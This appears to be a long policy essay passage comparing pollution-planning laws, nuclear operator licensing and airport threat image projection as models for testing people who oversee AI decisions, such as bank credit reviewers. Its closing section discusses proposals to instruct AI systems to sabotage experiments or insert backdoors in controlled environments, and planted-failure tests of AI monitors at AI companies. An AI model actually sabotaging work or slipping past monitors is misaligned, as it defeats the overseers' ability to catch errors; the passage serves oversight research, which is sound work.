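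Reporting thresholds create another problem, because a plant that uses slightly less of a chemical can stop reporting it. Stavins and Miller give the example of a plant that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals in 1992. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has dropped below the threshold. Its reported total falls from 1,000 pounds to 495, but its real total could be as high as 995.

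Massachusetts collects unusually good data on this because its plants report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, and can explain why they stopped reporting a chemical. About a third of those that stopped gave a reason, and the researchers used those answers to predict the reasons of the rest. They concluded that up to 40% of the decline in the state's reported releases might be due to the reporting thresholds rather than a real fall in releases. If the full 40% applied to the 87% fall the state advertised, the real fall would be about 52%.

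The 40% is a worst case, calculated as if every plant that dropped below the threshold kept releasing as much of the chemical as before while using less of it. The thresholds in the federal register apply in every state, so they would distort Bennear's comparison only if planning laws made plants more likely to fall below them. The laws may do this, because a Massachusetts plant that gets below the threshold for its only listed chemical avoids the plan and the fee as well as the report. Bennear examined whether plants under planning laws reported fewer chemicals, but the article highlights the effects on pounds released and source reduction.

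Even accurate figures would have a weakness, because they measure pounds rather than harm. A plant could replace 10,000 pounds of a mild irritant with 1,000 pounds of something that causes cancer and appear to have improved by 90%. A bank's catch rate would have the same weakness if it gave a trivial scoring error the same weight as one that made somebody lose their home.

These objections make the 30% figure uncertain, but planning probably had some effect. Bennear's and Bui's studies both found that state programmes reduced releases, even though they used different samples and comparisons. This is better evidence of a benefit than the before-and-after figures for meat or chemical accidents, although the benefit could easily be half what Bennear estimated.

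### Public figures alongside private plans

According to Stavins and Miller, the 14 states with planning laws also required plants to file public progress reports, and four states made plants disclose how much of each toxic chemical they used. Plants in every state had to publish their releases in the federal register. Bennear's study therefore estimates the combined effect of planning and extra publicity when all plants' releases are already public. It cannot show what planning would achieve if nobody outside the plant could see the results.

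The two duties may well support each other. The paint maker's managers learn from the plan where the toluene escapes, and the published figures give them a reason to care, because customers, neighbours and reporters can compare the plant with its competitors. Publication alone does not seem to be enough. Stavins and Miller found that chlorine plants that had to publish their releases were no more likely than others to adopt cleaner technology or close their dirtiest operations. Researchers who have studied the register as a whole disagree about whether it reduced pollution.

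Management programmes without outside pressure have a mixed record. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary programme for metal finishers, launched in 1998. Its members could show large improvements since 1992, but many of these came before the programme began. By contrast, in a campaign to clean up the Charles River in Boston, EPA combined a public goal for water quality with inspections and penalties, and researchers gave the enforcement much of the credit.

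None of the AI rules described earlier includes anything like the public figures on pollution releases. The EU's literacy duty and the Canadian directive lead to training records, which usually stay inside the organisation. The closest equivalent to the Massachusetts system would let the bank keep its training plan confidential but require it to publish how many planted errors its reviewers caught and how many correct scores they overturned. Somebody would have to audit these counts, as with the pollution figures.

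The studies also measure how planning affected pollution, not how training affected competence. None of them tested whether planners who had passed the state's examination wrote better plans than those who had qualified through experience, or whether workers became better at noticing leaks. A plant can often use less toluene by buying a different solvent, and the improvement lasts even if every worker forgets the training, but a bank that relies on reviewers needs them to notice errors every day.

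According to the model behind Bennear's work, planning duties work best when more effort in managing a risk reliably reduces it. Changing raw materials meets that condition, but tidying the inventory apparently does not. If a law required only a plan, a bank could comply by planning either regular practice on real scoring errors, which has some experimental support, or an annual online course, which has much less.

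## Nuclear control rooms: licensing by examination

American nuclear law examines the workers at a reactor's controls, whereas Massachusetts examines the specialist who approves a factory's pollution plan but not the factory's workers. Nobody may operate a power reactor without passing a written examination and a practical test, and operators must keep passing tests for as long as they do the job. The technicians who maintain the reactor need no federal licence, but their employer must run a systematic training programme for them. The law therefore imposes an outcome duty for operators and a process duty for technicians.

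### What the operators at Three Mile Island did not understand

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in its cooling system. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed.

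Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it, but the operators cut back the flow. A gauge showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank attached to the cooling system, and they had been trained not to let that tank fill up. The level was rising because water was boiling elsewhere in the system and the steam was pushing water into the tank. The pressure was falling at the same time, which should have suggested a leak. About half of the reactor's core melted.

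President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and university president. In their *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the commissioners agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but they did not think this explained its fundamental causes. They called the operators' training "greatly deficient" because, though it may have been adequate for normal running, it paid too little attention to serious accidents. Even the senior operators did not understand the plant well enough to make sense of what they saw. The commissioners also blamed institutions and equipment, and found that equipment failures had helped to hide the plant's true condition from the staff.

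The operators at Three Mile Island held federal licences, and candidates from the plant had scored above the national average in the licensing examinations. At the time, candidates could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass if their average across all sections was high enough. The operators' training simulator could not reproduce a rising water level together with falling pressure. So the law already required proof of competence in 1979, but passing the examinations was weak evidence that an operator could recognise this kind of accident.

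### How an operator earns and keeps a licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses operators under Part 55 of its regulations. A candidate first completes the employer's training programme. The candidate then takes a 75-question multiple-choice examination and an operating test, according to the agency's internal auditor (NRC OIG, 2024). A candidate for a senior licence, which allows the holder to direct other operators, answers another 25 questions.

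FindLaw's *Written examination* lists the subjects, which include emergency systems, radiation alarms, and normal, abnormal and emergency procedures. They also include heat transfer and thermodynamics, which an operator at Three Mile Island would have needed to interpret the rising water level.

The NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results* sets an operator's pass mark at 80%, or 60 of the 75 questions. A senior operator needs 80% of all 100 questions and at least 70% of the extra 25. If each question offers four answers, a candidate who knows 55 of the 75 and guesses the other 20 will score 60 on average. The operator's pass mark applies only to the total score, so all 15 permitted mistakes could be on questions about emergencies. The written part alone would therefore repeat some of the weakness of the 1979 examination.

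The operating test makes up for much of this. In the plant walkthrough, the candidate shows an examiner how to carry out particular tasks. Examiners also introduce faults in a simulator, which must behave like the candidate's own control room, and watch what the candidate does.

| Test | Who writes it | Who grades it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial written examination | The employer, with NRC approval, or the NRC on request | The employer, or the NRC on request |
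| Initial walkthrough and simulator test | The employer, with NRC approval, or the NRC on request | The NRC |
| Later written examinations and annual operating tests | Normally the employer | Normally the employer, though the NRC may hold its own |

Employers have an interest in easy examinations, because they need people to run the plant. Callan (1997), the NRC's executive director, nevertheless recommended in *Proposed Rule* that employers write every initial examination, but wanted the agency to keep the power to write examinations itself, partly to stay in practice and partly in case it lost confidence in an employer. The final rule let employers choose whether to write them, but the agency would go on conducting and grading the walkthrough and simulator tests, the parts closest to the job (NRC, 1998).

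Most employers now write their own licensing examinations. According to the NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 55, Operators' Licenses* (2025), the agency writes at least four initial examinations a year for commercial plants. It reviews and approves the rest before any candidate sees them.

A candidate who fails can reapply, but the waits grow longer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a candidate must wait six months after a second denial before applying again, and two years after each later denial. Every new application must describe the candidate's additional training.

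A licence lasts six years. During that time, holders must follow a requalification programme that runs for up to 24 months at a time, pass a comprehensive written examination in it, and take an operating test every year, according to the text of the regulation on FindLaw. An operator who fails has to retrain and pass before returning to duty. Employers mostly run these later tests, and the NRC checks them through inspections every two years.

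### The training rule for everybody else

Section 50.120 of the NRC's regulations covers other groups whose mistakes can matter just as much, such as maintenance technicians, chemistry technicians and operators who work outside the control room. At Three Mile Island, somebody had left shut two valves that should have supplied emergency water to the steam generators, and the control-room operators took eight minutes to notice.

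The rule requires what trainers call a systems approach. For a technician who calibrates water-level gauges, the employer must analyse the job, work out what the technician must be able to do, and design training to teach it. The employer must then evaluate whether the technician has mastered each objective, and later revise the training based on how technicians perform at work. This goes further than the clause that applied at Texas City, which required the employer to verify that operators understood the training but not to start from an analysis of the job. Still, the employer, rather than a federal examiner, sets and marks the technician's test.

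There are sensible reasons to treat the two groups differently. A colleague can check a gauge the day after a technician calibrates it, but an operator in an emergency may have minutes to act and nobody to correct a mistake. The other jobs also vary more, so the NRC would need many separate examinations to cover them.

The NRC wrote the rule because a court required it to. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress told the NRC to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on the training of plant staff. According to a Justice Department brief, these had to establish "instructional requirements". The NRC responded in 1985 with a policy statement that encouraged plants to have their training accredited by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had founded after Three Mile Island. According to the court opinion published by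 Justia, the statement did not make accreditation mandatory, and the NRC planned to consider after two years whether it needed to do more.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, petitioned the NRC for binding rules in 1986 and later went to court. Wald (1990), writing for the court, described the question as whether the NRC had to issue mandatory requirements or could simply encourage companies to meet them. The government argued that Congress had expressly allowed guidance. On 17 April 1990 the court ruled against it, holding that a policy statement with non-mandatory elements did not satisfy the law, according to ELR's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990). The NRC adopted section 50.120 in 1993.

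The ruling turned a voluntary training process into a legal duty, but it did not require anyone to pass a federal test. It may not have changed much inside the plants, because the industry was already accrediting its programmes. But a company that let its training slip could now be in breach of the law as well as out of favour with INPO. British firms that ignore the ICO's advice to test their reviewers with misleading data are in roughly the same position as American nuclear plants in 1985, when the training process was still voluntary.

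### Do the examinations make reactors safer?

Everybody who operates an American power reactor has a licence, so researchers cannot compare licensed operators with unlicensed ones in the same job. A comparison over time does not help much either. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer in the two decades after the accident, but plants also rewrote their emergency procedures, improved their control panels, bought better simulators and began to share reports of near misses. Researchers could compare the United States with Britain, where the operating company authorises its own control-room staff, but most British reactors are gas-cooled, so a difference in safety might be due to reactor design rather than licensing.

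Pass rates are no substitute for such a comparison. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Performance Trends between Fiscal Years 2013 and 2022* shows that the pass rate for ordinary operators stayed about the same, while the rate for senior operators rose steadily, mainly because they did better in the operating test. Better training could explain the rise, but so could easier tests or employers putting forward only the candidates they expected to pass.

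The NRC could partly separate these explanations by choosing at random which plants receive an examination that it writes itself. If candidates failed those examinations more often, that would probably mean the employers' versions are too easy. But four such examinations a year, with ten candidates each, would produce only 40 results, so it would take several years to detect a fall in the pass rate from 95% to 90%.

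To check the quality of the agency's questions, NRC examiners reviewed every question on scientific fundamentals in 14 examinations from 2022 and 2023 against the agency's criteria. The inspector general's audit led to one recommendation, that the agency find gaps in its process and keep its examination standards up to date. By April 2025 the staff had identified three actions in response, according to NRC OIG. Such reviews can catch badly written questions, but they cannot establish whether people who answer the questions correctly run a reactor better.

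#### Cheating and predictable tests

High-stakes examinations give people a reason to cheat. In 1981, two operators at the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island cheated in an NRC licensing examination, and the discovery reopened the hearings on whether that reactor could restart. In 2014, the US Navy said it was expelling at least 34 sailors over a ring that had shared the answers to a qualification examination at a nuclear training site for at least seven years. Neither case shows how common cheating is among civilian operators today, but the Navy case shows that examination answers can leak for years even in an organisation that takes nuclear safety very seriously, which puts every certificate issued during that time in doubt.

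The NRC requires employers to have procedures for examination security. It also grades a simulator test, so a candidate who has memorised the answers to 75 questions still has to handle a fault in front of an examiner. The simulator test would be much easier for a candidate who knew in advance which faults were coming.

Employers can also teach to the test without breaking any rule. The NRC used to hold a separate examination on scientific fundamentals and drew most of its questions from a published bank, so trainees could memorise the answers instead of learning the science. By February 2026 it had moved these questions into each plant's own written examination (NRC slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing*, 2026). That should make memorising less useful, but only if employers keep writing new questions.

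Teaching to the test is much less of a problem if the test resembles the job. A week spent practising leaks to pass a simulator test on leaks is useful training, but the crew may become good mainly at the leaks examiners like to use. The students in the spacecraft simulation who had practised with missed alarms still accepted a wrong diagnosis, and nuclear crews might similarly mishandle an accident that nobody had thought to simulate.

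#### From the simulator to the plant

The most useful thing to know about this regime is whether simulator results predict what crews do in a real emergency, but this is hard to find out because emergencies are so rare. Ordinary equipment failures would be better to study. Crews rotate through shifts, so chance mostly determines which crew is on duty when a pump breaks. Researchers could compare each crew's handling of the failure with its performance in its latest operating test.

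Suppose crews in the top half of the simulator results mishandle 5% of such failures and crews in the bottom half mishandle 15%. Researchers would need about 280 failures for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each of the country's 94 power reactors had one suitable failure every two years, collecting 280 would take about six years.

A comparison of operators' test scores with their later performance would need careful interpretation, because operators who fail have to retrain before they return to work. If the scores didn't predict performance, the test might be measuring the wrong thing, or the retraining might have worked.

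The case for the operating test therefore rests mainly on its content. Candidates must do something very close to the task itself, in front of a federal examiner whose salary doesn't come from the plant. That is a good reason to think the test excludes some people who would be dangerous at the controls, though nobody can calculate how many from the pass rates.

### What a licence costs

The NRC's supporting statement gives most of the figures needed for a rough cost estimate. Reactor owners spend 171,299 hours a year, which the NRC values at $54.3 million, on reporting and record-keeping under Part 55, which includes preparing the examinations. The agency spends another 28,827 hours, worth $9.1 million. These hours cover 94 training programmes, 63 at power plants and 31 at research and other non-power reactors.

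The two sums come to $63.4 million. If about 4,000 people hold licences, that is around $16,000 each per year. With 3,000 licence holders it would be $21,000, and with 5,000 it would be $13,000. The NRC prices every hour at its own fee of $317, which is probably more than many of the employers' staff cost, so the true figure may be lower. (The fee has since risen to $337, according to ANS's *NRC news*, from the American Nuclear Society.)

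This leaves out the time operators spend in training, which probably costs more than the paperwork. Suppose initial training takes 18 months full-time, operators then spend one week in six on refresher training, and an hour of their time costs $100. The initial training would cost $300,000, or $30,000 a year over a ten-year career, and the refreshers would add about $35,000 a year. With the $16,000, the total is roughly $80,000 per operator per year, not counting instructors or a simulator.

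But a plant would have to train its operators even if the law required no licence. The extra cost of making them prove their competence is probably much closer to $16,000 than to $80,000, and some of it may be avoidable. Duke Energy, which runs several nuclear plants, told the NRC that separate forms for renewing each licence were unnecessary because inspectors already review operators' results every two years. The agency replied that it would have to change its regulations first. In September 2026 it proposed a broad revision that would reduce routine reporting and "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff" (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

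Licensing the bank's 40 credit reviewers would cost $640,000 a year, at $16,000 each. The bank could test them for far less. At the usual 60 files a day, a reviewer would need less than two days to complete an examination of 100 old files, half of them with wrong scores. All 40 reviewers would need about 67 working days in total. The bank could then estimate a reviewer's catch rate to within about 11 percentage points if the true rate was 80%.

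### What an AI deployer shares with a nuclear plant

The NRC can review every examination because it deals with so few sites. A European supervisor could not do the same for every firm that uses a high-risk AI system, but it might for every widely used system. If 200 banks buy the same credit scorer, one examination could serve all of them, and the supervisor would have to approve it only once. The cost of writing good questions would then be spread over 8,000 reviewers instead of 40, assuming each bank has 40.

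AI deployers' biggest disadvantage is that their systems change often. A reactor's control room changes slowly, so after 18 months of training, a trainee will still be working with much the same plant. In that time, the bank's vendor would have updated the scoring system six times. Requiring the 100-file examination after each quarterly update would take about 267 working days a year, which is more than one full-time reviewer works. The bank could perhaps staff that, but it might not yet have found the new version's mistakes when the examination is due.

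Simulation is easier for the bank than for the nuclear plant. A nuclear simulator has to imitate a physical machine, and the NRC has to check that it still matches the plant. The bank can test reviewers with real files on the screen they use every day, as long as it knows the right answers. A company whose staff use a general-purpose chatbot often would not know the right answers.

Credit scoring errors are also common enough that the bank can test its reviewers during ordinary work, as airports test their screeners. A reactor operator may go a whole career without a serious accident, so a plant largely has to rely on simulated ones.

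For new kinds of reactor, the NRC now requires more proof of competence when a plant depends more on its operators. Under a framework it completed in 2026, control-room staff must obtain individual licences if the design relies on people to limit the harm from an accident. The rules for these licences begin with eCFR's *Operator licensing*. Other designs would keep the reactor safe without human help. According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), their staff can work under a general licence, which covers everybody who meets its conditions and reduces the need for site-specific licensing. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* still requires the employer to train and examine them.

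A law on AI could draw a similar line based on what happens when the overseer does nothing. If a second, independent check would stop a faulty output anyway, training and an employer's own test might be enough. At the bank, a wrong score that no reviewer catches leads to a wrongly refused loan, so its reviewers are in much the same position as the operators of a reactor that depends on them for safety.

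## Airport screeners tested with planted threats

An airport screener, like a reactor operator, may never face the event the job exists to prevent. But airports can test screeners on the job, without a separate simulator, by inserting fictional weapons into the images of real passengers' bags.

### How threat image projection works

This technique, threat image projection (TIP), runs inside the X-ray machine. Software adds a gun or an explosive to the picture of a bag without warning the screener, who either stops the bag or lets it through. A message then reveals that the threat was fictional. If the screener stops a bag with no planted image, a message shows that too, and somebody has to search the bag.

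The idea is older than airport screening. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Broadbent's 1964 remarks about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. When Route Fifty published *Is that a gun or just a security test?* in 2000, the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to bring TIP to American checkpoints, and its officials hoped the fictional threats would make screeners more diligent.

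The European Commission set requirements for threat image projection (TIP) in its 2015 aviation security regulation. The software can add a fictional weapon to the image of a real bag, or show an entirely fictional bag. It must give screeners no hint beforehand, show them their hits, misses and false alarms, and store each person's results for at least 12 months. National authorities must check that the images are realistic and up to date.

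### Certification and covert tests

American law requires airport screeners both to train for a set number of hours and to pass tests. New screeners must complete at least 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours of on-the-job training and pass an exam, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. They then have an annual proficiency review, which includes an X-ray image test and practical tasks such as pat-downs. Screeners who fail a part of the review two or three times can lose their jobs.

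The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs most American screeners, also sets a secret monthly target for the share of planted images each screener must catch. Anyone who falls below it must take remedial training. TSA runs covert tests as well, in which role players try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. It was running about 6,500 a year when GAO reported. A screener who fails one must retrain before returning to the same task.

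EU law treats screening more like a licensed occupation. People who operate X-ray machines must pass a standardised image test and renew their certification at least every three years. Certification confirms both that they completed the training and that they are competent.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) set out the certification process that applies from January 2026. A first certification requires a theory test or interview, a practical test and, for X-ray operators, the image test. Any training institute that certifies people for the authority must be independent of the firms that employ screeners and of the instructors who train them, although the authority can let certified instructors run the practical test. The renewal requirements for X-ray operators are looser than in 2015, when every renewal included an evaluation of their performance at work. Authorities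 may now accept a practical test instead. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) did not change these provisions.

The EU also lets airports measure operators' performance instead of requiring a set number of training hours. X-ray operators who train in a classroom or on a computer must spend at least six hours in every half-year on recognising images. Under the 2015 regulation, an airport can use threat image projection (TIP) instead if its library holds at least 6,000 images and the operator spends a third of their working hours on the machine.

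### Hit rate, false alarm rate and sensitivity

TSA's monthly target uses only the hit rate, the share of planted threats that a screener catches. A screener could reach 100% by stopping every bag, so a fair test also needs the false alarm rate, the share of harmless bags that the screener stops. Stopping too many bags soon causes a queue, which gives airports some protection. A bank reviewer who overturned every credit score would also catch 100% of the wrong ones, but the damage might take longer to notice.

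Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%. A screener with 80% hits and 10% false alarms has a *d′* of about 2.12 (0.84 + 1.28). A screener who stops 80% of dangerous bags and 80% of harmless ones has a *d′* of 0.

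The formula assumes that every bag arouses some degree of suspicion, that bags with weapons arouse more of it on average, and that the screener stops any bag above a personal threshold. *d′* is the distance between the two averages. A nervous screener with a low threshold catches more weapons and stops more harmless bags, but has the same *d′* as a relaxed colleague with equally good eyes. (This holds only if suspicion varies as much among dangerous bags as among harmless ones. Otherwise *d′* changes somewhat with the threshold.)

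The table applies the measure to the bank's reviewers, for 1,000 applications of which 50 have wrong scores.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every score | 0% | 0% | Undefined | 50 |
| Overturns every score | 100% | 100% | Undefined | 950 |
| Low threshold | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 105 |
| High threshold | 42% | 1% | 2.12 | About 39 |

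The last two reviewers are equally good at telling wrong scores from right ones. But because right scores far outnumber wrong ones, one of the reviewers more than doubles the bank's mistakes, while the other cuts them by over a fifth. Under a law requiring a hit rate of at least 80%, the reviewer who adds mistakes would pass and the one who reduces them would fail. If the law set a minimum *d′* instead, both would pass or both would fail. The bank's supervisor would need to see both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

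False alarms are harder to count than hits. TIP registers an alarm whenever a screener stops a bag with no planted image, but some of those bags contain a real prohibited item, such as a forgotten pocket knife. A bank reviewer's override rate likewise combines false alarms with errors caught. The bank could separate them by also planting files whose scores experts had already confirmed were correct.

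### How many planted errors are enough

If the law required proof that each reviewer catches at least 90% of errors, a test would need at least 29 planted errors, and the reviewer would have to catch them all. A reviewer whose true rate is exactly 90% would do so 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), so a perfect score shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%. With 28 planted errors, the probability would be 5.2%, just above the 5% limit. A test that allows one miss needs 46 planted errors, because a reviewer at exactly 90% would miss at most one of them 4.8% of the time.

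Getting the same proof from natural errors would take much longer. If one file in 200 contained an error, a reviewer would have to check about 5,800 files to encounter 29 errors, which would take 97 working days at 60 files a day. Somebody would also have to recheck all 5,800 files to learn which ones were wrong. With one planted error in every 20 files, the reviewer would encounter 29 in under ten days.

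But the test would fail most good reviewers. Someone who catches 95% of errors overall has only a 23% chance of catching all 29 planted ones. If all 40 of the bank's reviewers were that good, about nine would pass. Allowing one miss in a test of 46 errors raises the chance to 32%, and a test that gave such a reviewer an 80% chance would need roughly 200 planted errors. Allowing retakes, however, would make it easier for weaker reviewers to pass. A reviewer who catches exactly 90% of errors has less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing a single test, but a 44% chance of passing at least one of 12 monthly attempts.

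These calculations treat every planted error as equally difficult, but some weapons are harder to spot than others. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend pooling enough results for statistical analysis and drawing them from a large library that represents the range of real prohibited items. They also say airports should consider the weapon's angle, what lies on top of it and how cluttered the bag is. A reviewer who happened to be tested on the bank's 29 easiest errors could pass without showing much competence.

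### Whether testing improves detection

TIP may improve screeners' performance as well as measure it. People who search for something rare become less willing to raise an alarm, so they miss it more often. Planted threats increase how often screeners see a threat. They also give screeners feedback, which their ordinary work hardly ever does.

There is better evidence for practice in general than for planting threats during live work. Schwaninger and Wales report that screeners improved over a year of computer-based training away from the checkpoint, with software that makes the images harder as each person gets better. Researchers could test whether TIP helps screeners catch real weapons by switching it on at randomly chosen checkpoints and then sending covert testers to checkpoints with and without it.

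Something close to this experiment happened by accident when some airports received new X-ray machines between 2009 and 2012, and incompatible software left TIP switched off for long periods. TSA could have compared covert test results at those airports with results elsewhere, but GAO found that the agency had not systematically analysed TIP results nationally, even to look for trends. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports submitted no TIP data. According to GAO, TSA acted on the missing data in October 2016.

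Planted threats can also show when people need a break. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of TIP data in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more threats after ten minutes. The hit rate fell by 2% at first and then declined faster. The EU limits continuous screening to 20 minutes, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a University of Basel thesis, points out that little is known about how performance changes over time. The bank could compare catch rates in the first and last hours of a shift before deciding that 60 files a day is reasonable.

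### The covert tests of 2015

In April and May 2015, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general sent testers through American checkpoints with disabled handguns and simulated explosives hidden on their bodies. The official failure rate is not public, but ABC News reported in June that the testers got through in 67 of 70 attempts. If that figure is right, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 88% to 99%, which is too high for bad luck to explain.

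The tests covered body scanners, their software and the checkpoint's procedures as well as the staff, so a failure might have had little to do with anyone's competence. The testers were also looking for the system's limits, unlike most people with a gun in their luggage. The results therefore don't show that screeners miss 96% of weapons. Because the testers carried the items on their bodies, the results also don't measure how well screeners read X-ray images of bags. A screener could have an excellent TIP score and still let all of these testers through. The bank's tests would have the same gap if it planted only wrong scores and never tested whether reviewers notice a forged payslip.

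TSA responded with an eight-hour course on threats, equipment and procedures, and about 98% of screeners had completed it by the end of the 2015 fiscal year. Two years later the inspector general tested screeners again, and GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report with the same main title as the earlier one, notes that these tests again found deficiencies in their performance. Screeners may have improved in between, but neither GAO report gives scores that would allow a comparison, and TSA could not have determined this from the completion rate.

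At nine of the ten airports GAO contacted, screening officers learned of some changes in procedure by reading a notice in a binder and signing it. Officers told GAO that reading and signing the notice did not ensure they understood how to apply the change.

#### Who runs the test

TSA's routine covert tests had a different fault, because local staff ran them. In 2015, the agency paid a contractor to repeat the same kind of test at 40 airports. Screeners did worse against the contractor's testers, which suggested that the earlier scores were too high. One likely reason is that screeners recognised the role players, because airports had trouble finding strangers and borrowed people from other public bodies, including the FBI and the National Guard. The gap narrowed over the next six months, after TSA headquarters discussed the findings with the airports.

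An agency's own examiners can be stricter than outside ones. When TSA staff replaced a contractor as examiners in the annual proficiency review, the pass rate fell, and officials said the new examiners were less flexible. The rate rose again in 2015, after TSA split the review into quarterly parts and allowed practice runs before the graded attempt. Neither the fall nor the rise necessarily means that the screeners' skills changed.

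### What a bank would have to get right

A planted error has to look like a real one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes fictional weapons that float in mid-air or pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners who rated a sample of TIP images found such flaws in 24% of them and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. A screener who learns to notice floating guns will score well without getting any better at finding real ones. At the bank, an employee who plants an error by lowering a score might forget to change the explanation beside it, and reviewers would soon look for the mismatch. It would be safer to test reviewers with old files in which the system made a real mistake, as long as nobody recognises them.

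People also behave differently when they suspect a test. If the bank planted errors only on the first Monday of every month, it would learn only how carefully its reviewers work on those days. Planting errors at random times solves this, even if reviewers know about the practice. Knowing may make them more alert, but the bank benefits from that for as long as the planting continues. It could not use the same catch rate to justify stopping, because reviewers might then become less alert.

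At an airport, a missed TIP image does no harm, because the weapon does not exist. But if the bank lowers a real applicant's credit score as a test and the reviewer misses it, the applicant may lose the loan. The bank could instead invent the whole file, as in the EU's second kind of TIP image, which is easy when reviewers never meet applicants. Its software would have to delete the fake file before it reached the lending records or triggered a letter. If the bank altered a real file, it would have to hold the decision, restore the original score and have somebody review that score, because nobody would have done so yet.

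The most serious limit is that the tester must know the right answer. Even when a system outperforms experts, as Microsoft's diagnostic system outperformed general physicians, a hospital can plant an error it knows about by spoiling a good output, for example by attaching another patient's blood result. But this only tests whether physicians catch mistakes a person could think of, not whether they catch the system's own subtle errors, which may matter most. The hospital also cannot easily count false alarms, because when a physician overrides an ordinary diagnosis, there may be nobody at hand who can tell whether the physician or the system is right.

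### Trials and proposals for AI overseers

Researchers have begun to test people who check AI by planting errors, as in the Pakistani trials with flawed medical advice. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score. They randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they thought it came from AI.

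This result is worrying for the bank because an unfairly harsh mark is much like a wrongly refused loan. But the scores participants reviewed were all deliberately wrong, so the trial measures how readily people correct errors and cannot show whether they would have left correct scores alone. It was also an experiment rather than a continuing test of people in their ordinary jobs.

In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies periodically insert errors into AI outputs, track whether reviewers catch them and share the results anonymously with the team. Coney would also ask reviewers how confident they are, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. In a survey of 230 American bank professionals described in the same article, 34% chose automation bias as the human factor that most threatened their AI safety, more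 than chose any other answer. Anonymous results would be useful for training, but they could not prove that a particular reviewer is competent. The British data protection regulator also advises testing reviewers with misleading data, but neither its advice nor Coney's is binding.

The most ambitious proposals concern the companies that build AI. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert backdoors (hidden ways into software) in a controlled copy of a company's research environment. The company would report what share of these actions its oversight detected. They rate the feasibility as low to moderate and warn that a controlled experiment does not quite measure oversight in real work. *Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would apply signal detection theory, the source of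 *d′*, to people who judge debates between AI systems.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want governments to set a reporting standard that includes the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. They cite TIP as a precedent, along with the requirement that American medical laboratories analyse samples with known but undisclosed results or face sanctions. A second measure would record how often managers override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents on major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

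Apollo Research has already planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, know of no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them after software has filtered and summarised the rest. Planting flaws at the start of this process would mostly test the software, because few of them would reach a person. To test the people, the company would have to put flawed records directly among the 50. If it added five a week, it would have 29 results in about six weeks, but only for the review team as a whole. With ten reviewers sharing the work equally, it would need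 more than a year to collect 29 results for each.
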